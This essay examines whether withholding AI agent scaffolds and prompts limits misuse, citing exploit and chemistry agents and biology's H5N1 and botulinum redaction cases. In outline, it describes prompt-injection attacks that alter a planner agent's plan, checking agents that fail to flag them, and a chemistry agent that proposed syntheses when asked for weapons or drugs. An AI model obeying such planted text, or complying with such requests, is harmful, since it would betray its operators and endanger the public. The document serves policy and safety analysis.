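# Withholding agent scaffolding and prompts to limit misuse

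## What a scaffold is and why researchers withhold it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. By itself it cannot open a file, search the web or move a laboratory robot. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. The scaffold is everything that developers build around the model to make this possible: the prompts and the code that connects the model to its tools and runs the loop. When researchers show that an agent can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer or plan a chemical synthesis, they often publish the result but withhold some or all of the scaffold. They did this with a 91-line agent that exploited known software flaws and with Coscientist, an agent that plans and runs chemistry experiments. Researchers hope that withholding the scaffold will slow anyone who wants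 to use the agent for harm. Whether it does depends on how much the missing parts matter and how hard they are to replace.

Many developers now say "harness" where others say "scaffold". *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness and calls "harness" and "scaffold" near-synonyms. Where it separates them, "scaffold" means the structural code and "harness" means the finished product that contains it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) traces another usage, in which "scaffold" means what developers assemble before the model runs, although in practice the running system keeps reassembling it. These distinctions matter little for a research prototype, so "scaffold" can refer to the whole harness.

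### One pass through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses a harmless request to explain how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. The request is to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the software.

The scaffold first assembles a prompt, which is the text the model will read. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of tools with a description of each (one runs commands on the computer, another searches the web), a note on which folders the agent may write to, the name of the folder it is working in, and finally the user's request. The scaffold sends this prompt to the model. The prompt does not yet contain the README, so the model produces a short piece of structured text that names the command tool and a command for printing the file. Nothing happens on the computer until the scaffold recognises this text as a tool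 call and runs the command. The scaffold then adds the call and the contents of the README to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model.

The model can then choose its next action, such as writing a diagram into the file, and the scaffold carries it out and reports the result. The loop ends when the model returns an ordinary message instead of a tool call, here saying that it has added the diagram. A single user request can take hundreds of tool calls. Codex resends the whole history with every request to the model, because each is processed independently. When the history grows too long for the model to process, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version.

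The pattern goes back to *ReAct*, in which Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a language model alternate between written thoughts, actions and observations. They put a few handwritten examples in the prompt for the model to follow, without training it for this. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the model given one or two such examples scored 34 percentage points higher than systems that other researchers had trained on thousands of games.

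### What each part contributes

An agent's knowledge and decisions come from its model. The model is by far the most expensive part, and researchers who build agents usually work with one they did not make. They pay a company for access or download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can obtain and run.

The prompt describes the task, the available tools and how to call them. It may also contain worked examples or expert advice. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* (Ramos, Collison and White, 2024) notes that prompting leaves the model unchanged and that small differences in wording can change the output a great deal. A good prompt can therefore take many trials to find, even if it fits on a page.

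Tool wrappers turn the model's text into an action and turn the outcome back into text. Yao and colleagues wrote a small one for Wikipedia with three commands: fetch the opening sentences of a page, find a phrase on that page, and give the final answer. In 23% of the failed runs they examined, the search had returned nothing useful, and the model had trouble recovering. A wrapper for a laboratory robot works similarly, but writing one also requires knowledge of the robot.

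Orchestration code runs the loop. It keeps the history, decides when to stop, checks permissions and, in larger systems, divides the work among several model calls. Agents differ greatly in how much of this code they use. The smallest system that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines of code with one prompt template and one tool, while Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools, a permission system and a way for agents to start other agents. Barbaste and colleagues attribute the extra code in the large systems mostly to safety, error recovery, cost control and room for extension, and much less to success at the task.

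### What researchers can hold back

A scaffold is only one of the things a research team can leave out of a publication. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists several levels of disclosure, from basic results and insights through code and datasets to trained networks and easy-to-use tools. Each omission creates a different obstacle for anyone trying to repeat the work.

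Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Without them, an outsider has to train their own model, which takes computing power and skill. The best-known early case of withholding weights is GPT-2, a text generator whose larger versions OpenAI held back in February 2019 because it feared they would be used to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University soon trained and published their own version to show that partial publication was futile. Training data can be released separately from weights. The makers of Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles for research on detecting them, released their dataset and code immediately but initially gave the weights of the larger versions only to researchers who asked by email.

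Evaluators also withhold test questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises the government body's tests of more than 30 AI systems, leaves out the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Readers learn how well a model did at a dangerous task but not exactly what the task was. A team can also withhold the finding itself, so outsiders do not even learn that the result is possible.

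When researchers withhold a scaffold, the finding is still public, and readers can often rent or download the model. The missing parts are text and ordinary code, which can be written without a data centre. The paper usually describes these parts too, because other scientists could make little of the result otherwise. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks evaluators to state how they prompted the model, what tools it had, and what scaffold they used or how they developed it. It allows them to omit sensitive details if an independent body sees those details and vouches for the work.

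### Dual-use research and information hazards

The older idea of dual-use research, whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, helps explain why scientists might accept such omissions. An agent that finds weaknesses in a company's network at the company's request can also find them for an attacker. Happe and Cito's *Recognition Without Mitigation*, an audit of 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 on agents that attack computer systems, gives two ways such agents differ from an ordinary measurement study. Anyone who obtains the agent can aim it at a target that has not consented, and the agent's potential for harm grows without further work by its developers because the models that drive it keep improving.

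The second idea is the information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One of the several types he describes is the data hazard, which comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared person needs. Sometimes just demonstrating that something can be done makes imitation more likely. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially potent possibility among many, even if all the facts about it are already public.

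A prompt or a file of orchestration code is best described as a data hazard. Withholding it deals with that hazard but leaves the other two in place, since readers of the published paper still learn that the agent works and what it can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges in its brief *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that reporting on biology safety tests may raise awareness of how to misuse AI and so increase the risk under study. Bostrom also notes that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices someone trying to conceal something may conclude that it is valuable.

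### The argument in five premises

The case for withholding a scaffold rests on five premises:

1. The scaffold adds much to the agent's hazardous ability.
2. The scaffold is not available elsewhere, and rebuilding it is slow.
3. Some people who would cause harm would use a published scaffold and cannot make their own.
4. What the researchers hold back stays held back.
5. The harm that withholding prevents outweighs its cost to science and defence.

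The first four are empirical claims, though some are much easier to check than others. The fifth mixes evidence with a judgement of value.

An evaluator can test whether a scaffold adds much by running the same model on the same hazardous task twice, once in the researchers' scaffold and once in a simple public one. A model with no tools would be the wrong baseline, since anyone can give it a terminal by downloading a free scaffold. The UK AI Security Institute makes this kind of comparison for software engineering, testing the best scaffolds by outside developers against a plain ReAct loop. If the simple scaffold does about as well on a hazardous task, the researchers' scaffold adds little for that task and model. A scaffold that adds much to one model may also add little to its successor. One reason to take seriously the idea that scaffolds add much is a warning in the Frontier Model Forum's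 *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents and specialised biological tools may have capabilities in combination that are hard to see when evaluators test either alone.

The premise about availability concerns whether attackers would get the knowledge even without the publication, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers might work it out themselves or get it from one another. For a scaffold, the most direct way to refute the premise would be for someone to rebuild it from the paper alone and quickly match the original's performance on the same task with a comparable model. An equally good scaffold that is already public would also refute it. The case is harder when another research group is about to publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers disregard this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. On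 that view, one team's restraint can be right even if it achieves nothing alone, so the premise is partly about the field's norms as well as the facts of a single paper.

The hardest of these questions to observe is whether there are any attackers whom withholding would stop. Shevlane and Dafoe place such people in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are capable enough to apply the published work but not to produce it. They argue that code matters most to less capable attackers, because a strong attacker could reconstruct it from the paper. The zone could be empty. Weaker attackers may be unable to get even a finished agent to work against a real target, or may not read research and so would never have picked it up. Or everyone with the skill to use the agent may also be able to write it. Evidence of any of these would count against the premise that withholding stops someone, as would evidence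 that attackers prefer other tools. But the evidence has to cover attackers in general, since a state's hackers being able to build their own agents is little evidence about everyone else.

A withheld scaffold can still get out after the paper is published, through a leak, a theft or a later release by the researchers. Anthropic has not published the source of Claude Code, a commercial product that no one withheld as a hazard, but Barbaste and colleagues studied that source from a snapshot in circulation. One such leak shows that secrecy failed for one scaffold. Showing that it fails in general would require evidence that withheld scaffolds commonly get out before the delay has done any good. Even a few months of secrecy may be enough if defenders use them to repair the weakness that the agent exploits.

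Researchers must weigh the harm that withholding a scaffold prevents against the losses to science and possibly to defenders. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the same model can score very differently depending on the prompts and tools around it. Readers who cannot inspect these cannot judge whether the evaluators tested the model at full strength, and other researchers cannot easily repeat the test. Withholding may also hinder defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe hold that disclosure helps defence most where a fix exists and spreads easily, as with many software flaws, and least where no good countermeasure is available, as with some viruses. They tentatively conclude that publication helps attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of AI research. But their framework deliberately leaves out the wider benefits of open science, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to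 withhold a scaffold.

Evidence could overturn this last premise if it showed that withholding delays very few attackers but blocks many people who check results or build defences. Measurement cannot determine how much scientific knowledge a given reduction in risk is worth, so two people who agree on every number may still disagree. They would have less to disagree about if one of the first four premises were plainly false, because withholding would then prevent little or no harm, and even a small drawback would outweigh the benefit.

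## What authors of papers on hazardous agents have left out

Authors who withhold a scaffold rarely withhold all of it. Some have published neither code nor prompts. Others share the prompt on request, release a simpler version of the agent, leave out some of its tools, or publish nearly everything except the attacks that worked. All of them still describe in writing how the agent works. The best-known cases date from 2023 and 2024, when researchers built their agents on GPT-4, so those agents' success rates don't show what agents can do now.

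### Neither code nor prompts

The April 2023 preprint *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes) first described the chemistry agent later named Coscientist. Its planning module runs on GPT-4 and chooses among four actions: search the web, do a calculation in Python, consult laboratory equipment manuals, or run the experiment. In the hardest demonstration, the agent had to carry out two standard coupling reactions on a liquid-handling robot. It used a wrong name for one of the robot's modules, consulted the documentation, corrected its code and ran the procedure. Chemical analysis found the intended products.

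"Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models" left out its data, code and prompts, citing safety concerns, with a promise to release them in later versions. The researchers tested for misuse with 11 requests to make controlled drugs or chemical weapons. In four cases the agent proposed a synthesis and looked up how to carry it out. It refused two requests at once and five more after searching the web. The researchers made none of the substances, and they thought a determined user could get round many of the refusals. Eleven requests are too few to give a reliable rate. The researchers also did not put the same requests to GPT-4 without the scaffold, so the test does not show how much the withheld parts contributed to the four cases in which the agent complied.

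The preprint still told readers a good deal. It contains a diagram of the modules and describes what each one passes to the others. It reports that the cheaper GPT-3.5 was good enough for web searches, and it explains how the agent finds the right page of a long manual by comparing the meaning of its question with the meaning of each section. The appendices reproduce runs on harmless targets such as aspirin, with the agent's commands and the replies it received. Someone writing their own prompts could infer much of what the originals contained from these transcripts.

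A second case, from computer security, is *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024). A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its makers did not intend, and that the people running the system do not yet know about. The researchers built a team of agents to find and exploit such flaws in websites without being given a description of them. One agent explores the site and makes a plan, a second acts as manager, and six specialists attempt particular kinds of attack. The researchers tested the team on copies of 14 real flaws in a closed environment. With GPT-4, the team exploited 42% of the flaws at least once in five attempts, and 18% of single attempts worked. The two open-weight models they tried exploited none.

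Zhu and colleagues released neither code nor prompts because OpenAI had asked them to keep their agents confidential. But they named the programming libraries and outside tools, gave the number of reference documents each specialist received, and explained how they shortened web pages to save money. They also tested the system with parts removed. Calling the specialists at random, without the planner and manager, cut the success rate of single attempts by a factor of 13. Removing the reference documents roughly halved it, as did replacing the specialists with one general agent.

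Those last figures may be the most useful thing in the paper for someone rebuilding the system, because they show which parts are worth the effort. They are also the paper's main scientific finding. A team that wants to publish a new agent design has to explain why the design works, which limits how much the team can hide, even with the strictest form of withholding.

### A prompt on request

The same group had released slightly more a few months earlier. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) studied flaws that are public but that some operators have not yet patched. Fourteen came from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database, a public catalogue of software flaws, and one came from an academic paper. They affected websites, Python packages and software for running programs in isolation, and more than half were rated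 high or critical in severity. The researchers reproduced each flaw in a sandbox, gave the agent the public description, and checked by hand whether it had broken in.

With GPT-4, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws at least once in five attempts, and 40% of all attempts succeeded. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models failed on every flaw in the same scaffold. Two widely used vulnerability scanners also found none, though several of the flaws were of a type they could not examine. Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of those, so it was not simply repeating attacks it had read about. Attempts cost $3.52 on average, or $8.80 per success.

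Without the public CVE description, the agent exploited only one of the 15 flaws, although it correctly identified the vulnerability in a third of cases. Anyone can read CVE entries, so the researchers could not withhold one of the things that contributed most to the result.

Fang and colleagues did control the scaffold, and they described most of it. The agent ran a ReAct loop from LangChain, a free library. Its five tools were a web browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a code interpreter. The program was 91 lines long, including logging. The researchers presented this brevity as a finding because it shows how little work it takes to build such an agent.

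"LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities" withholds its agent's prompt but offers it on request. The paper gives the prompt's length as 1,056 tokens, or about 800 English words, and describes it as detailed and as encouraging the agent to be creative, try different approaches and not give up. Readers therefore know the prompt's length, tone and purpose, and lack only the wording. The paper sets no rule for who may have the prompt and describes no check on those who ask, so the arrangement is a very informal kind of tiered access.

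Fang and colleagues varied the model and removed the vulnerability description, but they did not test whether a plainer prompt would have worked as well. The nearest thing to evidence that the wording was worth protecting is their remark that another team's agent seemed to perform much worse on security tasks. They could not tell why, because that team had not released the details of its agent, but they suspected that the prompt explained most of the difference. If they were right, they withheld the most valuable part of their agent. But that is only a guess, and withholding the prompt leaves outsiders just as unable to check Fang and colleagues' result.

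They explained the withholding only briefly. OpenAI, which they had told about the work before publication, explicitly asked them not to release the prompts to the public. The paper does not give OpenAI's reasons, and a company may want such prompts withheld to protect its reputation as well as for safety. The authors added that withholding was normal practice, citing an earlier paper of their own and the paper that introduced GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The comparison with GPT-3 is weak, because a model costs far more to replace than two pages of text. When Zhu and colleagues later withheld their own code, they cited the group's two earlier papers and general guidance on disclosing software flaws, so the custom rests to some extent on one group's previous decisions.

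### A simplified version

Readers of the Coscientist preprint could expect the code with a later version of the paper. In the journal version, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, published in *Nature* in December 2023, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) wrote that they would fully release the data, code and prompts only after the United States had developed regulations on AI and its scientific applications. They named no law or date and did not explain what the regulations would have to contain. The timing of the release now depended on legislators, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that the condition had been met.

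In the meantime, the authors provided a simpler implementation. They warned that it might not produce the same results but thought it would help readers understand the approach. Unlike a written description, it gives an outsider a program that already runs. Connecting a model to its tools and getting the parts to exchange messages is tedious, and a simple working version presumably saves much of that work. The outsider would still have to do the tuning that made the full system perform well.

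The journal paper also describes what the full system can do in more detail than the preprint. It covers six kinds of task and includes comparisons that help readers judge the system's parts. In one, the authors asked several models to write out syntheses of seven common compounds and scored the answers from 1 to 5. A GPT-4 module that could search the web received top marks in every trial for four of the compounds, including aspirin and paracetamol. It was also the only system to reach a passing score for ibuprofen. The comparison shows that web access improves synthesis planning, whatever the exact wording of the prompt.

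According to the paper's availability statement, others could reproduce the work's outcomes using agent-building frameworks already under active development, which is in tension with the decision to withhold the code. The statement was meant to reassure scientists, but it applies to everyone. If it is true, a capable chemist with some programming skill did not need the withheld code, and withholding it could stop only people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who could run a finished agent but not assemble one. However, the paper reports no attempt to rebuild the system with such a framework, so the claim is an opinion rather than a result.

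The journal's reviewers had access to Coscientist through a web application, so they could see what the agent did and verify statements about it without receiving the parts needed to copy it. The STREAM standard later allowed a similar arrangement.

### A subset of the tools

ChemCrow, another chemistry agent built on GPT-4, appeared in the same month as the Coscientist preprint. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) connected the model to 17 tools, including a literature search, a price lookup and programs that predict reaction products or plan syntheses. The agent planned the syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts. Expert chemists preferred ChemCrow's answers to those of GPT-4 alone on most of the harder tasks, but GPT-4 did better on well-known molecules such as paracetamol, whose preparation it could recall from its training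 data.

In June 2023 the authors released ten of the 17 tools and cited safety concerns as the reason for withholding the complete code. The public set later grew to 12. On the package's page, ur-whitelab's *Chemcrow* (2023), the developers instead attribute the missing tools to restrictions on the use of APIs, the interfaces through which a program calls another organisation's service. They also warn that the package will not give the same results as the paper.

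Safety concerns and outside dependencies may both explain why the ChemCrow release is incomplete. The 2024 journal version of *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* lists what each tool depends on. The tool that classifies reactions runs on proprietary software. Three others, which predict reactions, plan syntheses and carry them out, use an IBM service that requires registration, and the tool that carries out syntheses also needs access to a robotic laboratory. The ChemCrow team could not have released these dependencies even if it had seen no danger in doing so. An incomplete release is therefore poor evidence that the authors withheld anything for safety reasons, and anyone counting cases of withholding has to look at the stated reasons.

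A reader of the ChemCrow papers can tell exactly what is missing, because the authors describe each tool, name the database or service behind it, and have published the records of their experiments. How hard it is to fill a gap depends on the missing tool. A programmer can write a new wrapper for a public database, but still needs an account to use someone else's laboratory robot. Some of the outside services have substitutes. For example, ChemCrow's developers offer downloadable programs that replace the IBM service for predicting reactions and planning syntheses.

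ChemCrow also has a built-in safety check. When a user asks how to make a molecule, the agent compares it with lists of chemical weapons and their precursors and stops if it finds a match. The journal version adds a warning for molecules that only resemble a listed one. The check can prevent accidents and stop careless or casual users, but a user who can edit the code can remove it. Withholding code is aimed at people who would alter the agent in this way.

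### Everything but the successful attacks

More recent authors have tended instead to publish the method and restrict its products. In *RedCodeAgent*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) built an agent that tests whether other companies' coding agents can be induced to write or run harmful code. They announced that the code and data were available online, but said in their ethics statement that the release was controlled. They restricted the parts most directly open to misuse, such as the full set of attack prompts that had worked and the agent's memory of past successes, which it consults when it meets a similar task.

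An experiment in the same paper suggests that restricting the memory achieves little. The agent needed a memory to perform well, but filling it with past successes in advance made little difference to overall performance. An agent that starts with an empty memory soon builds up its own, so anyone who obtained the released code would lose only a modest head start, at least against the kinds of target that Guo and colleagues tried. Restricting the successful prompts probably does more, since a reader could otherwise paste them into a product that has not yet been fixed. That benefit lasts only until the maker repairs the weakness or someone runs the agent and finds new prompts.

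In the mildest cases, an author publishes a pattern for an attack and leaves readers to adapt it. *PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) studies systems in which one agent makes a plan, a second carries it out and a third checks the result. An attacker plants text in something the planner will read, such as a web page or tool output, which changes the plan before any work begins. Wang sorts these attacks into four types, according to whether the planted text changes the goal, the order of the steps, the facts or the agent's idea of its role.

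Results varied widely across 3,479 runs with nine models. With GPT-5 in all three roles, the checking agent flagged the plan as drifting or unsafe in 68% of attacked runs. With DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, the attacks did not change the plans. With GPT-4o, the attacks changed the plans, but the checking agent, which ran on the same model, almost always reported no problems.

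Wang defines the attacks by what they change and supplies templates in an appendix. Each template has to be fitted to a particular system and task, but a person or a language model can do this easily. The paper also explains why the attacks work, how to disguise them, and which models are most susceptible. It omits finished attacks on named targets, but it is doubtful whether this still counts as withholding, since a reader who wants to make one has nearly everything needed.

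### What a conference asks authors

No common rule governs these choices, though NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, comes close to having one. Under "Safeguards" in a required checklist, authors must state whether they have described precautions for responsibly releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The examples given are language models, image generators and datasets collected from the internet. Prompts, tool wrappers and orchestration code are not clearly either data or models.

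A team that pays for access to GPT-4 and writes 91 lines of code around it releases no model. If its only data are entries from a public catalogue of security flaws, it releases no dangerous dataset either. The team could truthfully answer that the question about safeguards for released models and datasets does not apply, even though its agent breaks into websites. Another team in the same position could answer yes and describe withholding the prompt as its safeguard. Because the wording permits both answers, a tally would show little about how often researchers withhold scaffolds.

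Fang and colleagues and Guo and colleagues each explained their omissions in an ethics statement, Zhu and colleagues in a paragraph on ethical considerations, and Boiko and colleagues in the data availability note that the journal prints at the end of an article. Each explanation is a few sentences long, and none includes an estimate of how long a reader would need to rebuild the missing part.

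## How biology has handled dangerous methods in print

Biologists have argued about what to leave out of dangerous papers for far longer than the builders of AI agents have, and they have also tried withholding details. In 2011 a US government board asked two teams of flu researchers to publish their findings without the methods, but the attempt failed within months. In 2013 a team in California announced a new toxin without its genetic sequence. The sequence stayed unpublished for just over a year, which caused some difficulty for other laboratories.

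### Who decides, and at what stage

In February 2003 the Journal Editors and Authors Group, which included the editors of the leading journals *Nature* and *PNAS*, published its *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security*. The group recognised that an editor may sometimes conclude that a paper's potential harm outweighs its potential benefit to society, and said the editor should then have the paper changed or decline to publish it. The clause leaves the judgement to the editor and does not specify what to cut. The decision also comes very late, because by the time a manuscript reaches a journal the work is finished and its authors may already have described it at seminars and meetings.

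The US government has little power over a finished manuscript. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2013), a report for Congress, states that the government bars the publication of basic research only when it classifies the results. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which funds much of American biology, has no authority over journals. HHS once tried to discourage a journal from publishing a paper on botulinum toxin, but the journal published it anyway.

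The government can still attach conditions to its grants and give advice, which comes from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of experts in biology, law and security. The board realised early on that much of biology is dual-use in some sense, so it defined a narrower class, "dual-use research of concern", which others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. From 2012 the government checked the projects it funded for such research while they were under way, to find problems before anyone had written a paper. Later policies gave universities a part in the checking and added separate rules for pathogens that might cause a pandemic. A 2024 policy combined the two sets of rules.

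That policy did not take effect as planned. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to start, the White House issued Executive Order 14292, which gave its science office 120 days to revise or replace it (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The order also suspended federal funding for some of the riskiest research in the meantime. The office missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the government, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. The replacement appeared on 28 July 2026 (National Institutes of Health, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

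The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which is work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could have serious consequences for society. Work that might produce such a result can go ahead only after review. The lead scientist first has to state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps to weigh the risks and benefits, and a single independent body for the whole government then makes a recommendation to the funding agency. Scientists who find that their funded work has crossed into the banned category must stop and report it within 24 hours, and an institution can lose its federal life-science funding for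 up to five years for violations. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees, and the suspension from 2025 stays in force until the new system is running.

The policy is much milder on publication. It encourages journals to consider special review procedures for risky manuscripts but leaves the decision to editors. The plan a scientist agrees with the funder may include warning a journal before submission and managing how the team shares information. The policy doesn't list details that authors must remove. American policy now relies mainly on stopping the experiment, which makes sense for research that needs a laboratory and a grant.

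The ban fits AI agents less well. The U.S. Government's definition of serious consequences includes information hazards, but the ban does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of security concerns. The ban would not normally apply to scientists who built an agent to design pathogens on a computer until they proposed to make those pathogens.

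### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that began infecting people in 1997. It rarely passes from one person to another, but by February 2013 the World Health Organization had confirmed 615 human cases, 364 of them fatal. Scientists did not know whether the virus could ever spread easily among mammals until 2011, when two teams with NIH funding each altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*.

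The NSABB reviewed both manuscripts that autumn. It unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Board members called this recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences, in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They wanted to warn governments that such a virus might arise naturally, without telling anyone how to make it. Researchers who publish an agent's results but withhold its scaffold are making much the same trade-off.

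In December 2011, HHS passed the recommendation on as a request that the authors and editors were free to refuse. The editors agreed to consider it only if flu researchers and health officials who needed the full details could get them. The government began developing a secure way to deliver them, and the flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this line of research.

In February 2012 the WHO held a two-day meeting of 22 experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. They all agreed that nobody could set up a redaction system quickly, according to *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) from CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota. The group preferred to publish both papers in full after a delay. Only Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the research, disagreed with that preference.

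The NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. According to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board now voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some revision. Both papers came out within three months.

The board had meanwhile learned from Fouchier that his virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air. Its members had all read the same manuscripts and heard the same classified briefing, but they disagreed. The majority concluded that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term and might help health officials watch for dangerous strains in nature. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse immediately, and doubted that existing surveillance systems could make much use of the data.

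The board had also learned that the government still had no way to share the redacted details. Gottron and Shea point out that the board never stated how much weight it gave this compared with the new scientific information. The majority also insisted that Fouchier leave out any further information that would help someone build a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that redaction is a bad idea in principle, but it does show that a redaction can fail for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous the details are.

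### Why redaction proved hard to administer

The main difficulty was that the government could only let a paper be published in full or classify it. According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), there was still no way in November 2012 to give such findings only to people who needed them. Someone would have had to decide who qualified in every country where the virus circulated, and then stop those people from passing the details on.

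An international agreement made this harder. Under the WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, adopted in 2011, countries share samples of dangerous flu viruses and in return receive some of the benefits of research on them. Fouchier and Kawaoka had received their samples through the WHO's network. If the United States had decided who could read the results, some countries might have considered the agreement broken and stopped sending samples. That would have weakened the surveillance that the research was meant to improve.

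Export law was a further obstacle. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) recall in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern* that the NSABB learned the journals had to publish either all of the methods and results or none of them, partly because of export controls. US rules generally exempt openly published research, but details that a team withholds and sends privately to chosen laboratories abroad may lose that exemption. The Dutch government required an export licence to publish an H5N1 paper. Each team had also submitted its work to a journal in another country, so no single government had control over both the laboratory and the publisher of either paper.

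After this experience the NSABB listed four features that might justify restricting a flu paper:

- The research creates a virus that could do substantial harm.
- The harm could come soon.
- Vaccines, drugs and other defences are missing or inadequate.
- Misuse would take little further information, and only skills, equipment and materials that are easy to obtain.

The board did not require all four, and it admitted that applying them would come down to informed but subjective judgement.

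### The toxin with a missing sequence

Botulinum toxin, made by bacteria, is the most poisonous substance known. Scientists knew of seven types, all with antitoxins, until October 2013, when Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health described what looked like an eighth, which they named type H. They had found it in a sample from a baby with botulism, and the antitoxins they tried did not neutralise it. Arnon feared that the genetic sequence would help someone make a weapon that no treatment could counter, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its rule that authors must deposit such sequences in a public database. Casadevall and colleagues, most of them journal editors, praised the decision and knew of no earlier redaction for security reasons in the life sciences. They also asked how other scientists would get the data and when the secrecy would end.

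NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) established from interviews and internal emails that the idea of withholding the sequence came from Arnon. His department first told the press that federal agencies had asked for the sequence to be withheld, then admitted that they had not. One of the journal's reviewers had warned that the paper would be of little value for medicine or defence without the sequence, and suggested waiting a year or two and then publishing everything. Fouchier similarly told Scientific American that the team should have waited for an antitoxin and released all the information at once.

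Arnon worried that anyone could request the sequence under California's public records law, and that hackers would try to steal it. To keep it secret, his team deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off its computers' hard drives. Few authors who withhold a prompt describe similar precautions.

The government wanted the live bacterial strain to test its stockpiled treatments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for it in 2011 and received it in January 2014. In September 2012 an NIH official wrote to Arnon that he was close to giving up on what might be a serious gap in the country's defences. An army scientist told NPR that his colleagues could have had a head start of two years or more. Outside the government, Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School repeatedly asked for the sequence but did not get even part of it. He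 said that without it, laboratory tests could not identify patients poisoned by the new toxin. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, could not check whether the toxin was a new type.

The alarm faded within a year of the CDC obtaining the strain. Its scientists found that the antitoxin already in the national stockpile protected mice (NPR, *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded*, 2014). The toxin turned out to be a hybrid of two known types. The lead CDC scientist, Susan Maslanka, told CIDRAP that Arnon's team had used an older military antitoxin, which she guessed was less potent. Food and Drug Administration scientists who knew of these results published the sequence in December 2014.

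Arnon's concern did have some basis. Existing antitoxins neutralise the new toxin between 20 and more than 500 times less efficiently than they neutralise standard ones, according to *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a 2018 review. But the secrecy had been justified by the claim that no available treatment worked. That claim was wrong, and the secrecy had kept other scientists from finding this out sooner.

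The problems seem to have come mostly from how Arnon withheld the strain and sequence, and less from the sequence's absence from the printed paper. The CDC needed the strain to test its antitoxin, and Arnon could have supplied it without publishing the sequence. The journal's editors had expected him to share both with reputable scientists. In a commentary summarised by CIDRAP, Keim, who generally approved of the redaction, wrote that other laboratories should have received the strain sooner, perhaps before publication, and the sequence under confidentiality agreements. Instead, scientists had to determine the sequence again from the strain. Keim proposed that a neutral third party hold such data in future, as Microsoft researchers arranged for a protein-design study in 2025.

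The benefit is much harder to judge, since nobody can tell whether withholding the sequence stopped anyone. Rummel doubted the sequence would have been much use for a weapon. Someone who produced the toxin from the sequence alone would lack the proteins that normally surround and stabilise it.

### Skill that no paper contains

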